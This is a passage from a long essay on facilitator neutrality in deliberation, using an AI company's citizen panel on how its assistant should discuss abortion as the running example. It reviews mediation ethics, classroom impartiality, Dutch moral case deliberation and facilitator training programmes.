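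Using neutrality as a guide can also lead people to decisions they regret. One of the Brisbane mediators had let a parenting dispute settle on terms that disadvantaged a woman who hadn't taken legal advice, because the woman wanted it over and neutrality seemed to allow it. The mediator was still struggling with that decision. Drawing on a study of community mediation, Mulcahy (2001) warns in *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality* that describing neutrality as an aspiration encourages people to ignore the harm it might do. That seems right. Showing that an ideal can guide conduct doesn't show that it is a good one, so the four arguments still matter.

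### Hiding a view or declaring it

One objection is that appearing neutral makes a facilitator's bias more dangerous by hiding it. Suppose a facilitator thinks that an AI assistant should never take sides on abortion. If she says so at the start, participants can allow for it when she asks one of them a pointed question. Otherwise, they may mistake her steering for good facilitation.

In 1967, the British educationist Lawrence Stenhouse took charge of the Humanities Curriculum Project, a course for pupils aged 14 to 16 that included controversial issues. According to MacDonald (1975) in *Safari Profiles*, the project's premises were that the teacher chairs a discussion, protects differences of opinion instead of seeking consensus, and accepts a responsibility not to promote a personal view. The teacher is still responsible for the quality of the learning. The project required this neutrality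 "at this stage of education", so the pupils' age was part of the case for it. That part applies less to adults on a panel, whose facilitator doesn't grade them.

Kelly's *Discussing Controversial Issues* (1986) compares four roles for teachers. Under exclusive neutrality, teachers keep controversial issues out of the classroom, and under exclusive partiality, they promote one answer as correct. Under neutral impartiality, they run an open discussion without revealing their views. Kelly preferred committed impartiality, in which teachers state their views and still give competing views a fair hearing.

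*Social Studies Teachers’ Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion* (2006) reports interviews with twelve secondary teachers in a rural county in the north-eastern United States. They generally rejected disclosing their own views and preferred to be impartial facilitators, partly because they saw no guarantee of a tolerant environment. Teachers elsewhere were more divided. Kelly and Minnes Brandes (2001), in *Shifting Out of “Neutral”*, found five positions on whether neutrality is possible or desirable among twelve beginning teachers, all committed to social justice. Both studies report teachers' beliefs and do not measure how disclosure affects pupils. As a compromise, Living Democracy's *Managing controversial issues in the classroom* advises teachers to make their views known when students question their impartiality.

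A facilitator's view may still do harm after she declares it, since the partisan moderators at Yale argued openly and still swayed votes. Participants could discount her opinion accurately only if they knew how much it affects her conduct, and she may not know that herself. Declaring her view also adds pressure, because the one person at table four who wants the assistant to call abortion wrong would then have to disagree with the woman who decides when he speaks.

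But the objection does show that facilitators shouldn't claim to have no view when they have one, as they often do. They can honestly say, "I have a view, and I'd rather not tell you until you've voted," which still keeps the view out of the discussion. Telling participants after the vote, and telling the company too, would get much of the benefit of disclosure without the pressure. In the made-up example, a company that knew the facilitator's preference and its strength would be 57% confident instead of 70%.

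The retired mediator who campaigns for abortion rights can't keep her views private, because half the city already knows them. She would do better to tell the participants herself before a neighbour does. Her campaigning also differs from a private opinion because it publicly commits her to an answer on abortion, and participants could reasonably want to know that before agreeing to have her as facilitator.

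### Impartial about the answer but not about the process

Sprain and Carcasson accept that "pure impartiality is impossible" and propose what they call passionate impartiality. Facilitators should care about their community and democracy, and should openly favour including people, exchanging reasons and running a process that deserves trust. But they shouldn't favour a particular answer. A student facilitating a meeting on poverty can badly want the town to reduce it, but mustn't push for a bigger welfare budget or for abolishing welfare.

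They describe several ways to bring in a missing perspective, each a little less impartial than the one before. At table four, the facilitator could first ask to hear from someone who hasn't spoken, then ask whose views the group has overlooked. If that produces nothing, she could ask what a particular person, such as a Catholic nurse, might add. Finally, she could speak for an absent person herself: "I can imagine a woman who had an abortion at seventeen saying that she'd want a straight answer. How would you respond?"

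She hasn't given her own opinion, but by the end she is choosing who speaks and what they say. Sprain and Carcasson justify this by the commitment to inclusion and insist that it applies to any relevant view the group is missing, often a conservative or business one. They also want facilitators to deal with false claims. If someone says the assistant already tells users abortion is wrong, the facilitator can ask whether anyone has seen evidence to the contrary, or point to the briefing materials.

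This describes good facilitation better than silence does, but it gives facilitators a lot of discretion. Someone who wants the group to hear more from one side can nearly always call that inclusion. Sprain and Carcasson admit that their principle describes a grey area, and rely on openness and reputation to limit abuse. They suggest, for example, publishing the raw notes from meetings and inviting criticism of how organisers framed the issue. A local centre that wants the town to invite it back has more reason to be careful than a facilitator whom a company flies in for one weekend. A bias towards democracy also isn't neutral between all moral views, since some religious believers think that no vote or discussion has any authority over the morality of abortion.

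In *Q&A*, an interview by Involve, a British organisation that runs citizens' assemblies, Dom Ward calls it a myth that facilitators have no personal views. Ward, who has facilitated for about five years, says the skill is in setting those views aside. He had to learn that people can take a nod as agreement, so he tries to show that he is listening and values a contribution without commenting on its content. He begins by telling participants that he will speak only to look after the process. He then asks open questions, avoids leading ones and finds ways to invite quieter people in, which he says can take some trial and error.

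His guiding principle is to be "impartial but not necessarily neutral". He means that he offers no opinion on which proposal is better, but steps in when people's behaviour does harm. If the problem is minor, a look around the table or a reminder of the group's own guidelines is often enough, and he intervenes directly if it gets worse. He finds careless remarks the hardest to handle, such as a stereotype someone repeats without noticing, because he may be imagining offence that nobody has taken.

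Ward's line between content and behaviour is harder to apply to abortion. When one participant tells another who has had an abortion that she killed a child, the remark is cruel, but it also states the speaker's whole position, that abortion kills a child. A facilitator who asks for a gentler word than "killed" takes a side on the content. The facilitator can stay neutral while asking the speaker to talk about abortion and not about the other participant, as long as she would also step in if that participant called the speaker a misogynist.

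## Objections to neutrality when the question is a moral one

A facilitator who asks a speaker for a gentler word than "killed" has taken a side, even if she only meant to keep the discussion civil. Critics of neutrality think this happens very often on moral questions, but they disagree about what a facilitator should do. Some want different rules of discussion, others want her to help the weaker speakers or protect the interests of people who aren't in the room, and a few would let her tell participants that they are wrong.

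### Ground rules that favour some speakers

Suppose a group agrees to stay calm and give reasons that anyone could accept. One man thinks the assistant should keep its view of abortion to itself, because a company shouldn't influence millions of people on a matter of conscience. He can say this calmly, and it sounds like a reason anyone could accept. A woman who had an abortion at nineteen and regrets it wants the assistant to warn girls in the same position. She may well cry, and her reason is her own experience. A facilitator who enforces the rules equally will end up silencing only her.

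According to Scudder (2015), the political scientist Lynn Sanders, in *Against Deliberation* (1997), and the philosopher Iris Marion Young both argue that allowing only rational argument undermines neutrality. They say it favours people who already have power, including white men, and excludes groups that communicate in other ways, such as through emotional speech or rhetoric.

Young (2001), in *Activist challenges to deliberative democracy*, wrote an imaginary dialogue between an activist and a deliberative democrat. The activist distrusts invitations to deliberate because he thinks processes that look fair are "usually biased toward more powerful agents" (quoted in Fung, 2005, *Deliberation Before the Revolution*). But according to Drake (2007), in *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*, Young concluded that democracy needs both activism and deliberation, even though the two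 usually can't happen together.

A defender of neutrality can reply by relaxing the rules. Sanders herself proposed testimony, in which people tell their own experience in their own way without having to turn it into an argument. The facilitator can accept the woman's story, or a verse of scripture, and then ask the group what it means for the assistant. The philosopher David Estlund would sometimes go further. He thinks the limits of civility should widen when power has interfered with reasoning, so that sharp and disruptive speech becomes a legitimate remedy. He was writing about political expression in general, but his view suggests that the facilitator should let the woman shout if two men have talked over her for ten minutes.

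Relaxed rules aren't neutral in effect either, since someone who thinks personal stories distort moral judgment will be at a disadvantage in a group that welcomes them. A bad rule is also still bad when it is enforced even-handedly. In *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, the mediator and law professor Joseph Stulberg (2012) gives the example of a tenant who stops paying rent because her landlord painted the walls white instead of the dark blue she had asked for. A mediator who insists that this is no legal defence and that she must pay is being impartial, because he would say the same to any tenant, but he has also decided the outcome. If he had let them explore other options, the landlord and tenant might have agreed that she could paint the walls blue and later pay for repainting them.

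The objection succeeds against a facilitator who claims that her rules are neutral. It gives her a reason to explain the rules, let participants change them and then apply the new ones to everyone, but not to bend the rules for the side she prefers.

No rule can remove the whole problem, though. *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* argues that when the concepts people bring to a debate mostly reflect the outlook of advantaged groups, others struggle to make themselves understood even under the fairest rules. A woman who thinks her abortion was wrong, but would make the same choice again, doesn't fit "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The facilitator can give her more time, but the group will still lack a word for her position.

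### Help for people with less power

If a lawyer and a cleaner each get two minutes to speak, the lawyer will probably make better use of the time. *Opening the black box* (Zubizarreta and Escobar, 2024) discusses why scholars of deliberation have paid so little attention to facilitators. Oliver Escobar, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, thinks one reason is that many of those scholars neglected inequality. He wants facilitators to reduce differences in power between participants and to challenge any "unhelpful cultural norms" that participants bring with them.

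Escobar argues that no discussion has a natural form that a facilitator could leave alone. People always follow rules when they talk, and where nobody has designed those rules, they usually reflect who has status and rhetorical skill in the wider society. A facilitator who holds back therefore leaves a lawyer's advantage over other participants in place. Escobar allows for exceptions, such as communities with their own tradition of talking as equals, but sixty strangers chosen by lot don't have such a tradition.

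The usual reply is that a facilitator can help someone like the cleaner finish a thought without supporting their view. To test whether she is doing this, she can ask herself if she would give the same person the same help if he held the opposite view. She will find it easier to answer honestly if she decides whom to help before she knows what they think, for instance by tracking who has spoken least.

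Facilitators can also help participants before the discussion starts. The mediator Bernard Mayer described a study of child protection cases in Alaska during a panel discussion published as Mayer, Stulberg and colleagues (2012), in *Core Values of Dispute Resolution*. Parents in these cases face lawyers and social workers who know one another and work together constantly. The researchers randomly assigned some families to a process in which mediators could spend three hours preparing them. Mayer says this led to better discussions and to richer, more durable agreements, but he gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The company could offer its sixty participants similar preparation without knowing or caring what any of them thinks.

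Helping a person is harder to separate from helping their view once people start talking. If the quiet participants mostly share an opinion, helping them speak will help that opinion, as the strict speaking rule at Yale seems to have done. This is a weak objection, because the opinion gains by being heard.

A bigger difficulty is deciding who has less power. At the same table, one facilitator may see a young woman who has had an abortion among people who disapprove, while another sees an elderly Catholic without a degree among confident graduates, and both could be right. Escobar's "unhelpful" norms raise the same problem, because a secular facilitator might count deferring to a priest as unhelpful, while the Catholic considers it part of living well. A facilitator who tries to disrupt that norm to reduce the Catholic's disadvantage is also opposing the Catholic's moral view.

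Escobar's argument supports unequal help, including extra preparation for some participants and firmer limits on those who dominate. It doesn't support distrusting a view because powerful people hold it, since powerful people hold both of the main views on abortion, for example.

### Responsibility for people outside the room

Most of the people affected by the panel's recommendation won't be there, including teenagers who ask an AI assistant about abortion because they don't dare ask anyone else. A dispute between two mediation scholars more than thirty years ago is still a good guide to what a facilitator owes those absent people.

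In *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, Susskind (1981) argued that environmental mediators should take responsibility for the result. He thought a labour mediator can leave fairness to the union and the employer, because everyone knows who the parties are and they will meet again in a few years. In a dispute over a dam, it often isn't clear who should take part, and the harm may fall on people outside the negotiation or people not yet born.

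Susskind cited one mediator who had helped to settle a dispute over switching a Massachusetts power station from oil to coal, which might worsen acid rain across the Northeast. Another had settled a fight over a water project near Denver, on terms that might eventually leave residents with severe shortages. Those residents had never had a chance to choose anyone to speak for them.

Susskind concluded that mediators should make sure that somebody represents and protects absent people with a stake, that agreements are as fair and stable as possible, and that they set good precedents. Mediators should probably also withdraw if a party wants an agreement that would be unjust to anyone, including people outside the negotiation. He accepted that this might make them appear less neutral and lose them the parties' trust.

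In *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, a reply in the same journal, Stulberg (1981) objected that a mediator doesn't know who the absent people are, what they would have said or what matters most to them. He also asked who had authorised the mediator to block a deal that both sides accept. Even if she could identify the best outcome, he argued, it wouldn't be her job to insist on it, and he compared giving her that job to inviting "philosopher-kings" into citizens' affairs. He thought people should use some other procedure if mediation can't protect the public interest.

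Stulberg added that people confide less in a mediator who wants a particular result. The mediator in Denver was a congressman who had publicly supported one side's position. Anyone negotiating in front of him had good reason to hide which compromises they might accept.

Stulberg's mediator still cares about injustice. Suppose an employer and a union agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy. The mediator should press them on whether the policy is legal or rests on principles they would want everyone to follow. She should also ask whether their own members and the authorities will accept it, and whether it serves their interests. If they still want it, she can leave. But Stulberg insists that she then acts as a private person with a conscience, like a soldier given a monstrous order, and not as a mediator.

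When Susskind and Stulberg met again on the 2011 panel with Mayer, their positions were closer than their articles suggest. Susskind said he had never meant that a mediator should speak for a missing group. He would ask the parties whether that group should see a draft, or offer to take it to them himself. If the parties refused, he could insist only by leaving. Stulberg would also have a mediator ask about absent people, but mainly those with enough power to wreck the agreement later. So in practice they disagree mainly about people without that power, and the teenagers who use the assistant are a clear example.

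Susskind's position is stronger for the AI company's panel than for mediation. Stulberg's case depends heavily on respect for parties settling their own affairs. The panel's sixty members are recommending how an assistant should talk to strangers, so a facilitator who asks about those strangers isn't interfering in a private bargain. The argument about confiding in the mediator also matters less, because the participants mostly aren't bargaining and have no fallback positions to hide.

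Stulberg's point about knowledge still holds. A facilitator who announces what teenagers want from the assistant is guessing. It would be better to ask some of them, which has to happen before the panel meets or between sessions. Mayer made a similar criticism of the whole debate. He thought mediators at the table have little power to secure a fair result and that the design of the process matters more, including who takes part and how much time they have. But process design doesn't help with people nobody can ask. Writing later in *Building Consensus*, Susskind still lists it as an open question whether fairness requires someone to stand in for future generations.

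### Moral questions that are no longer open

Treating a question neutrally implies that it is open, and some moral questions aren't. Few people would ask a facilitator to balance an astronomer with someone who thinks the earth is flat. Suppose a participant proposes that the assistant should discuss abortion with men but tell women to ask their husbands. A strictly neutral facilitator would record this with the other proposals and ask for arguments on both sides, which would treat the equality of women as an open question.

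Defenders of neutrality can reply that people with strong moral convictions nearly always think the question is settled. Many opponents of abortion consider it as clearly wrong as any other killing, while many supporters consider a woman's right to choose as clear as her right to vote. A facilitator who takes sides whenever she feels certain will do so on the questions that divide people most, so she needs a test for when to give up neutrality that doesn't depend on how certain she feels.

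Writers on education have looked for a test for which questions are open, because teachers have to decide which ones to present as controversial. The simplest test is whether people disagree. In *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), the philosopher of education Michael Hand rejects this test because people disagree about many questions on which one side has no good case. He also rejects a political test, which closes any question that the public values of a liberal democracy already answer. He defends an epistemic test, under which a question is open if people can hold opposing answers without going against reason.

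Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, in *The Political Classroom* (2015), give more weight to whether a question is politically live. Signs of this include court cases, elections, legislation and active political movements.

The proposal about husbands fails Hand's epistemic test, and it fails the political test because in most democracies no serious party campaigns for anything like it. It passes only the disagreement test, because at least one participant believes in it. Abortion easily passes the disagreement test and, in the United States, the political test. It is harder to say whether it passes the epistemic test. Careful philosophers have defended both sides, which suggests that neither is contrary to reason, but some people on each side would say that the other is.

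Each test also has a weakness that matters for AI. If a question counts as open whenever it is politically live, a well-funded campaign can reopen a settled one, and the list of open questions will vary by country and year. Same-sex marriage was a live legal question across the United States in 2010 and much less so after the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling. An assistant with users in a hundred countries would face a different list in each. Hand's test avoids these problems, but someone has to judge what is contrary to reason, and that person will have their own view on questions such as abortion.

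The company is asking what an AI assistant should say about abortion, which makes neutrality a little easier, because someone who thinks the moral question is settled can still be unsure what the assistant should say.

The facilitator is badly placed to apply any of these tests, because she would be deciding alone and in seconds, against someone who can't appeal. The company would do better to publish its limits before it recruits anyone, such as that it won't accept an answer that treats women as less entitled to information than men. People could then object to the limit or decline to take part, and the facilitator could point to it without relying on her own moral judgment.

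A company might close questions for its own convenience. For example, it might rule out the option that its assistant shouldn't discuss abortion at all. Any list of closed questions should therefore be short and give a reason for each, and the panel should be able to say in its report that the company chose the wrong questions to close.

### Whether an ethicist may steer the group

If a facilitator may correct a participant's facts, one trained in moral philosophy could perhaps correct his ethics too. An ethicist who has spent twenty years on arguments about abortion can often see that a principle someone has just proposed leads to a conclusion he would hate. It seems negligent for her to keep quiet and let the group base its recommendation on a bad argument.

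Sanchini (2022), in *Democratic Deliberation and Public Bioethics*, reviews the reasons many people doubt that anyone is an expert on morality and finds none of them decisive. Ethicists disagree with one another, but so do experts in other fields. The philosopher Terrance McConnell pointed out that rival schools of ethics often accept the same moral rules and argue about the reasons for them. Ethicists rarely solve a dilemma once and for all, but people call doctors experts even though doctors don't always cure their patients.

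David Archard made a subtler objection, that moral philosophers have no special knowledge because they build their theories from common-sense morality, which everybody has. Eric Vogelstein replied that equal access to moral truth doesn't make everyone equally good at finding it. Even if Archard is right about where moral theories come from, an ethicist could still help by organising what other people already believe.

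These replies support a fairly modest kind of expertise. Sanchini distinguishes knowing the academic field of ethics from being much better than other people at judging what to do. According to her review, the usual view is that ethicists know moral theories and argue carefully, which makes them good at clarifying a moral problem but doesn't entitle them to settle it. Their authority is also weak in a democracy because they are hired by institutions rather than elected.

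Having better moral judgment than any participant isn't enough to justify an ethicist in steering the panel, because she could make its decisions worse. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, which the ethicist finds 80% of the time and each of the 60 participants finds 60% of the time. If the participants judge independently and vote, the majority will be right more than 90% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If the ethicist persuades them all to follow her, the panel will be right only 80% of the time. The group's real advantage would be smaller, because people who discuss a question don't judge it independently. And if most participants share the same prejudice, the group will do worse than the ethicist.

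Sanchini also compared two styles of moderation in a large laboratory experiment on deliberation about reproductive genetics. The participants were students whose initial attitudes matched those of a representative sample of the population. An active moderator helps people form their preferences, while a passive one only prevents domination and interference so that people can talk as equals. The style of moderation could significantly change the outcome, and the effects of deliberation were sometimes delayed until some time after the session. Participants preferred the passive moderator.

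Sanchini concludes that the passive moderator comes closer to democratic ideals than the active one or a "moral expert" who interferes with other people's decisions because she knows better. The participants' preference is relevant to whether people will accept a process, but it doesn't show that they reasoned better, since they may just enjoy being left alone. The delayed effects also matter to the AI company, because a vote on the last afternoon could miss some of how the discussion, and perhaps the facilitator, changed people's opinions.

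Ethics consultants in American hospitals are expected to be neutral only within limits. They help patients, families and clinicians who disagree about treatment. *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation*, published by the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, recommends "ethics facilitation", in which the consultant helps the people involved reach their own decision, but only from the options that law, hospital policy and accepted ethical standards allow. The society says consultants should neither impose their own moral views nor accept whatever everyone in the room agrees on. If a family and a surgeon agreed to operate on a competent patient who had refused, the consultant would have to tell them that they can't.

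This works because hospitals have fairly clear limits, including a large body of consent law that the consultant didn't write. There are no equally developed rules for what an AI assistant may say about abortion, so an ethicist who tells participants that an option is ethically unacceptable may be reporting only her own opinion. Participants might follow it anyway. Sanchini cites evidence that advice from hospital ethicists strongly influences decisions even when nobody has to take it.

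The company could get most of the benefit of an ethicist by inviting her to address the panel as a witness, preferably with another ethicist who disagrees with her. She could then say that an argument is bad, and participants could answer back without worrying that she decides when they speak next.

### From inviting someone to speak to calling an option wrong

A facilitator has many options between saying nothing and telling participants what to think. The table below lists some of them, roughly in order of how much influence they give her over the content of the discussion.

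| What the facilitator does | Example at table four | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Invites a silent member to speak | "Is there anything you'd like to add?" | Nearly everyone, including defenders of strict neutrality |
| Accepts a story, anger or scripture as a contribution | "Tell us what happened to you, and then we'll ask what it means for the assistant." | Sanders and Young |
| Gives more help to people with less power | Stops the lawyer so that the cleaner can finish | Escobar; Sanchini, where it prevents domination |
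| Corrects a false fact | "The briefing says the assistant doesn't give its own view at present." | Sprain and Carcasson |
| Names a missing viewpoint | "What might a sixteen-year-old who can't tell her parents want?" | Sprain and Carcasson; Susskind, as a duty |
| Presses the group on its principle | "Would you want this rule if the company held the opposite view?" | Stulberg, when an agreement looks unjust |
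| Rules an option out under a published limit | "The panel's terms don't allow different answers for women and men." | The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, in hospitals |
| Calls an option wrong on her own authority | "It would be wrong for the assistant to condemn abortion." | Defenders of the moral expert |

Correcting facts comes fairly early in the table, but it can be risky on this topic. Someone who says that life begins at conception may mean that a new organism exists from that point, which is a biological claim, or that it has a right to life, which is the moral question itself. A facilitator who "corrects" him has probably confused the two. She can ask him which he means, as long as she is equally quick to question someone who says that an embryo is just a clump of cells.

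Supporters of these steps also differ in how far they go. Sanchini's passive moderator only prevents domination. Stulberg's mediator will press people hard about an agreement that looks unjust but won't tell them what to agree on. Susskind's mediator asks the same sort of questions on behalf of people with no power, and treats a fair result as part of the job. Both mediators would withdraw rather than take part in a serious injustice. Escobar wants facilitators to challenge inequality, but that alone doesn't commit him to the last two steps, because a facilitator can change who gets heard without judging what people propose. Hand's test could justify a teacher in telling a class that a closed question has a right answer, but a facilitator's job isn't to teach.

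The facilitator of the company's panel would do best to stop after pressing the group on its principle, unless the company has published a limit that plainly applies. Up to that point, the group remains free to disagree with her. If she called an option wrong, the group would technically still have that freedom, but because she also controls who speaks and writes the summary, the company would no longer know whose values the summary described.

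This will sometimes put the facilitator in an uncomfortable position. Suppose the participants agree that the assistant should shame any user who mentions having had an abortion, and no published limit rules this out. She can ask them who those users might be, and whether they would accept the same treatment for something they had done themselves. If they still want it, she has to record the proposal accurately, along with any dissent. She can also refuse to facilitate the next session and tell the company why.

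## What trained facilitators and mediators learn, and what difference it makes

A facilitator needs self-control, listening skills and practice to record a proposal she finds cruel. People who want a trained mediator to run deliberations about AI assume that mediators learn these things, and mediators largely do. But they train to help people settle disputes, which isn't the panel's task. Dutch hospitals train people for a job much closer to facilitating the panel.

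### From positions to interests

Suppose two neighbours take their argument over a fence to a mediator. She explains the process and asks each to give their account without interruption. One demands a two-metre fence and the other demands no fence, and these demands are their positions. The mediator then asks why each wants this. The first needs to stop a dog from escaping, and the second needs light for the tomatoes growing along the boundary. These needs are their interests, and they conflict much less than the positions do.

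The mediator may also meet each neighbour alone, in what mediators call a caucus. There the gardener might admit that he would pay half the cost of a fence that let the light through. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), a code that the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution share, forbid her to pass this on without his consent. But she can ask both neighbours to consider other kinds of fence. If they agree on wire mesh and on who pays and by when, the dispute is over, even though neither has changed his mind about fences.

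This works because each neighbour wanted his position as a means to something else. But a mediator who asks the man at table four why he wants the assistant to call abortion wrong may hear that abortion kills a child. He isn't protecting an interest of his own, so she can't look for another way to meet it. She can't split the difference either, because neither he nor the woman who wants the assistant to defend the right to choose believes that abortion is "somewhat wrong".

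Mediators also help people trade concessions, which is even less suitable here. Suppose the company also asks its panel about assisted dying. Of the 60 members, 25 want the assistant to call abortion wrong, and a different 25 want it to defend assisted dying. Each proposal would lose by 35 votes to 25. If the two groups agree to support each other, both proposals pass by 50 votes to 10. In a negotiation that might be a good deal, since each side gives up what it cares about less. But the company would conclude that most of the panel wanted both answers, when most members opposed each one.

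Asking about interests is still useful, because the panel's question is only partly about abortion. The man may also worry that his daughter will ask a chatbot and never talk to her parents. The company can address that, for instance by having the assistant encourage young users to talk to an adult they trust, and the woman who disagrees with him about abortion might well support it. By asking why, a mediator can separate practical worries, which people may be able to resolve, from convictions, which the facilitator should help people explain without pressing them to agree.

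Private meetings transfer less well from mediation to deliberation. If a participant gives the facilitator a reason in private, the rest of the group won't hear it unless he repeats it or she passes it on, in which case she chooses the wording. Talking privately can still help when someone is upset or has said nothing all morning, and a trained mediator will probably handle that conversation better than most people.

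Several other mediation skills transfer to deliberation with little change. Mediators learn to listen to someone they dislike, check that they have understood, slow an argument down before it becomes a fight, and draft wording that both sides will sign. That drafting skill could help the two dissenters at table four write a joint description of their disagreement. Reframing needs more care. A mediator may help both neighbors by turning "he's a bully" into "you'd like him to ask before he cuts your hedge". But if she turns "abortion is murder" into "you're concerned about the unborn", she weakens the speaker's claim.

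### What the mediators' code requires

The Model Standards define impartiality as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice". A mediator must decline a case that she can't conduct impartially, and must withdraw if she discovers this during the mediation. She must also avoid conduct that gives the appearance of partiality. The code therefore covers treatment and appearance most directly of the four senses of neutrality. It doesn't require her to guarantee that the way she runs the session won't affect the outcome.

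Other parts of the code use "should", which means a mediator may depart from them only for very strong reasons. She should not treat people differently because of their background, their values and beliefs, or their performance at the mediation. Performance is easy to overlook when the question is a moral one. In a discussion of abortion, for example, a facilitator who gave less time to someone who argued badly would break the rule, even if she had no opinion on the issue.

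The rules on conflicts of interest would affect some of the six people who applied to run table four. A conflict can arise from a relationship with a participant or from "involvement by a mediator with the subject matter of the dispute". The retired mediator's campaigning for abortion rights and the company employee's work for the firm that makes the assistant probably both count. Each applicant would have to disclose the conflict and could then run the table only if all six participants agreed. But if others might reasonably think the conflict undermined the integrity of the process, the applicant would have to withdraw even if all six participants objected.

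These rules don't have the force of law unless a court or regulator adopts them, and they were meant for parties who can walk out. The code treats the parties' right to choose their mediator and help design the process as part of self-determination. Members of a panel seldom have the right to choose their facilitator, and often have no right to help design the process.

### From a case to a reasoned judgment

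Moral case deliberation is a structured discussion in which a small group of professionals examines a moral question from their own work, with a facilitator who doesn't give an opinion. Stolper, Molewijk and Widdershoven (2016), in *Bioethics education in clinical settings*, describe a common form, the dilemma method, with an example session at an institution for people with intellectual disabilities.

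Suppose a care worker at such an institution tells her colleagues about a resident with diabetes who keeps taking sweets from the kitchen cupboard. She doesn't know whether to lock it. The facilitator first helps the group state the moral question as a choice between two actions and name the harm in each. Locking the cupboard would humiliate the resident, and leaving it open would endanger his health. Her colleagues then ask for facts until they can imagine themselves in her place.

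Next, they list the people involved, what each of them values and what that value would require. The resident's sister values his health and thinks the staff should lock the cupboard, while the resident values running his own life and thinks they should not interfere. The participants then look for alternatives, such as buying different sweets, before each decides individually what would be right. Each participant writes down the value behind their choice, the value it sacrifices and how they would limit the damage. They compare answers only after doing this, and then see what they can conclude together.

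The method has ten steps. *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of research on ethics support in health care, reports that sessions in two Dutch teams providing transgender care took between 50 and 116 minutes. According to the Embassy of Good Science's *Moral Case Deliberation*, a guide to using the method in research ethics, participants ask open and critical questions to bring out the assumptions behind each view and see how these apply to the case, rather than starting by deciding who is right.

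This suits the AI company's panel better than mediation does, because participants can still disagree at the end of the session without the facilitator having failed. The company would also learn more from the written judgments than from a vote. A participant might write that the assistant should set out both sides because a company shouldn't put pressure on people's consciences, even though this leaves a frightened girl without the answer she asked for. The company would then know what that participant was willing to give up. Carson's warning about early votes applies here too, since people may defend a judgment once they have written it down. The dilemma method limits this problem by leaving the individual judgment until late in the session.

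The method has a drawback on a public panel. Care workers bring a case from their own experience, but most panel members have never had to decide what an AI assistant says, so someone has to supply the case. The panel will probably favour a gentler answer for a pregnant sixteen-year-old writing at midnight than for a man who wants help winning an argument with his wife. A facilitator could reduce the influence of the chosen case by using both and asking whether the group's reasons apply to each.

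A deeper difficulty is that participants in moral case deliberation must be willing to assess their own moral convictions critically, as *Do we understand the intervention?*, an article on evaluating ethics support, points out. Hospital colleagues can usually accept that because they share a duty to the same patients. But someone who believes that God forbids abortion may object to listing that belief beside "privacy" and "kindness" in a column of values, as if he should weigh it against them. He could still weigh what an AI assistant should say, so the facilitator should make that the question for the exercise and leave his belief out of it.

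### How long people train, and at what

The Model Standards set no minimum hours of training for mediators. They allow anyone to mediate if the parties are satisfied with the mediator's competence, but add that training, experience and cultural understanding are often necessary. A basic course of about 40 hours, with a good deal of role-play, is common in the United States.

Facilitators of moral case deliberation get more specific training, which Amsterdam's university medical centre (VUmc) has offered since 2007, Stolper and Molewijk (2021) report in *How to Train and Assess the Quality of Facilitators*. Applicants to VUmc's six-month *International Online Course to become Facilitator Moral Case Deliberation* don't need to know any ethical theory, but they need some experience of moderating groups. They must also be able to run at least four sessions between the training days, preferably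 where they work. Trainees and trainers fill in nearly identical forms, with open questions about the trainee's own goals and 56 closed questions about skills and attitude, so trainees can compare their ratings of themselves with their trainers' ratings.

Hospitals often use shorter courses. In a psychiatric trial, *A two-center pilot study on the effects of clinical ethics support*, the chief medical officer chose two experienced and respected staff members from each ward. They had three days of training, with self-study and practice in between, and then ran monthly sessions for their colleagues. They were both trained and members of the ward, although their colleagues hadn't chosen them. The course in *Implementing ethics reflection groups in hospitals* took one day and included a workshop in which participants practised on a dilemma that one of them had experienced. An even shorter version,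 for one or two people, left out the workshop.

*Training nurses to facilitate and implement CURA in palliative care institutions* describes a programme that taught nurses to lead short discussions of moral problems at work. The programme included 15 hours of meetings and online study. The nurses also practised at least twice with colleagues while another trainee observed.

The longest training described here is for students at Colorado State University. According to the Center for Public Deliberation's *Student Associate Program*, they spend about four hours a week on the program in their first semester, or about 60 hours over fifteen weeks, and attend one to three public forums. They can then take a three-credit practicum, which adds 135 hours at 45 hours a credit, although the Center counts data entry and other team work towards this.

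Sprain and Carcasson described the programme's student training in 2013. The course began with democratic theory and an all-day workshop on a facilitator's basic moves, such as paraphrasing, asking a probing question or moving the group on. Students then ran practice forums, and a more experienced student gave each of them written feedback. They also watched themselves on video, transcribed part of the discussion and explained why they had stepped in when they did. This exercise seems especially useful for learning impartiality, because a student who asks "why?" of only one side can see it in her transcript.

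Other organisations train people who already have jobs. Colorado Humanities (2025) advertised a two-day course in Denver that certifies everyone who completes it to run community conversations with the organisation. MosaicLab's *Masterclass insights trainees share learning journey* describes a programme in which 25 people first spent two days as participants in a condensed citizens' assembly. Ten facilitators then took a three-day masterclass and helped the firm's directors run a real deliberation.

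| Training | Length | Practice | Who gives feedback or judges readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| American mediators | No fixed hours in the code; basic courses often about 40 hours | Usually role-play | The parties must be satisfied with the mediator's competence |
| Moral case deliberation, Amsterdam | Six months | At least four sessions | Trainee and trainer, on matching forms |
| Nurses in palliative care | At least 15 hours, plus practice | At least two sessions with colleagues | Trainer and other trainees |
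| Colorado State students | About 60 hours, then up to 135 in a three-credit practicum | Practice forums, then public meetings | Experienced students, and the trainee on video |
| Colorado Humanities | Two days, 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Planning and facilitating conversations | Certificate on completion |
| MosaicLab and newDemocracy masterclass | Two days, then three | A live deliberation | The firm's directors work alongside trainees |

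Hours of training alone are a poor guide to what people can do afterwards, and a certificate for a two-day course shows only that someone attended. *Moral Distress Consultation Services* describes teams that help hospital staff who feel unable to do what they think is right. These teams use a better test. New consultants, who already have experience in clinical ethics, take a four-day course if they can, then watch sessions and sometimes take notes. They lead a session only when they feel ready and a senior consultant agrees, and the senior consultant stays in the room as backup. A commissioner could copy this by having new table facilitators take notes at one event before they run a table at the next.

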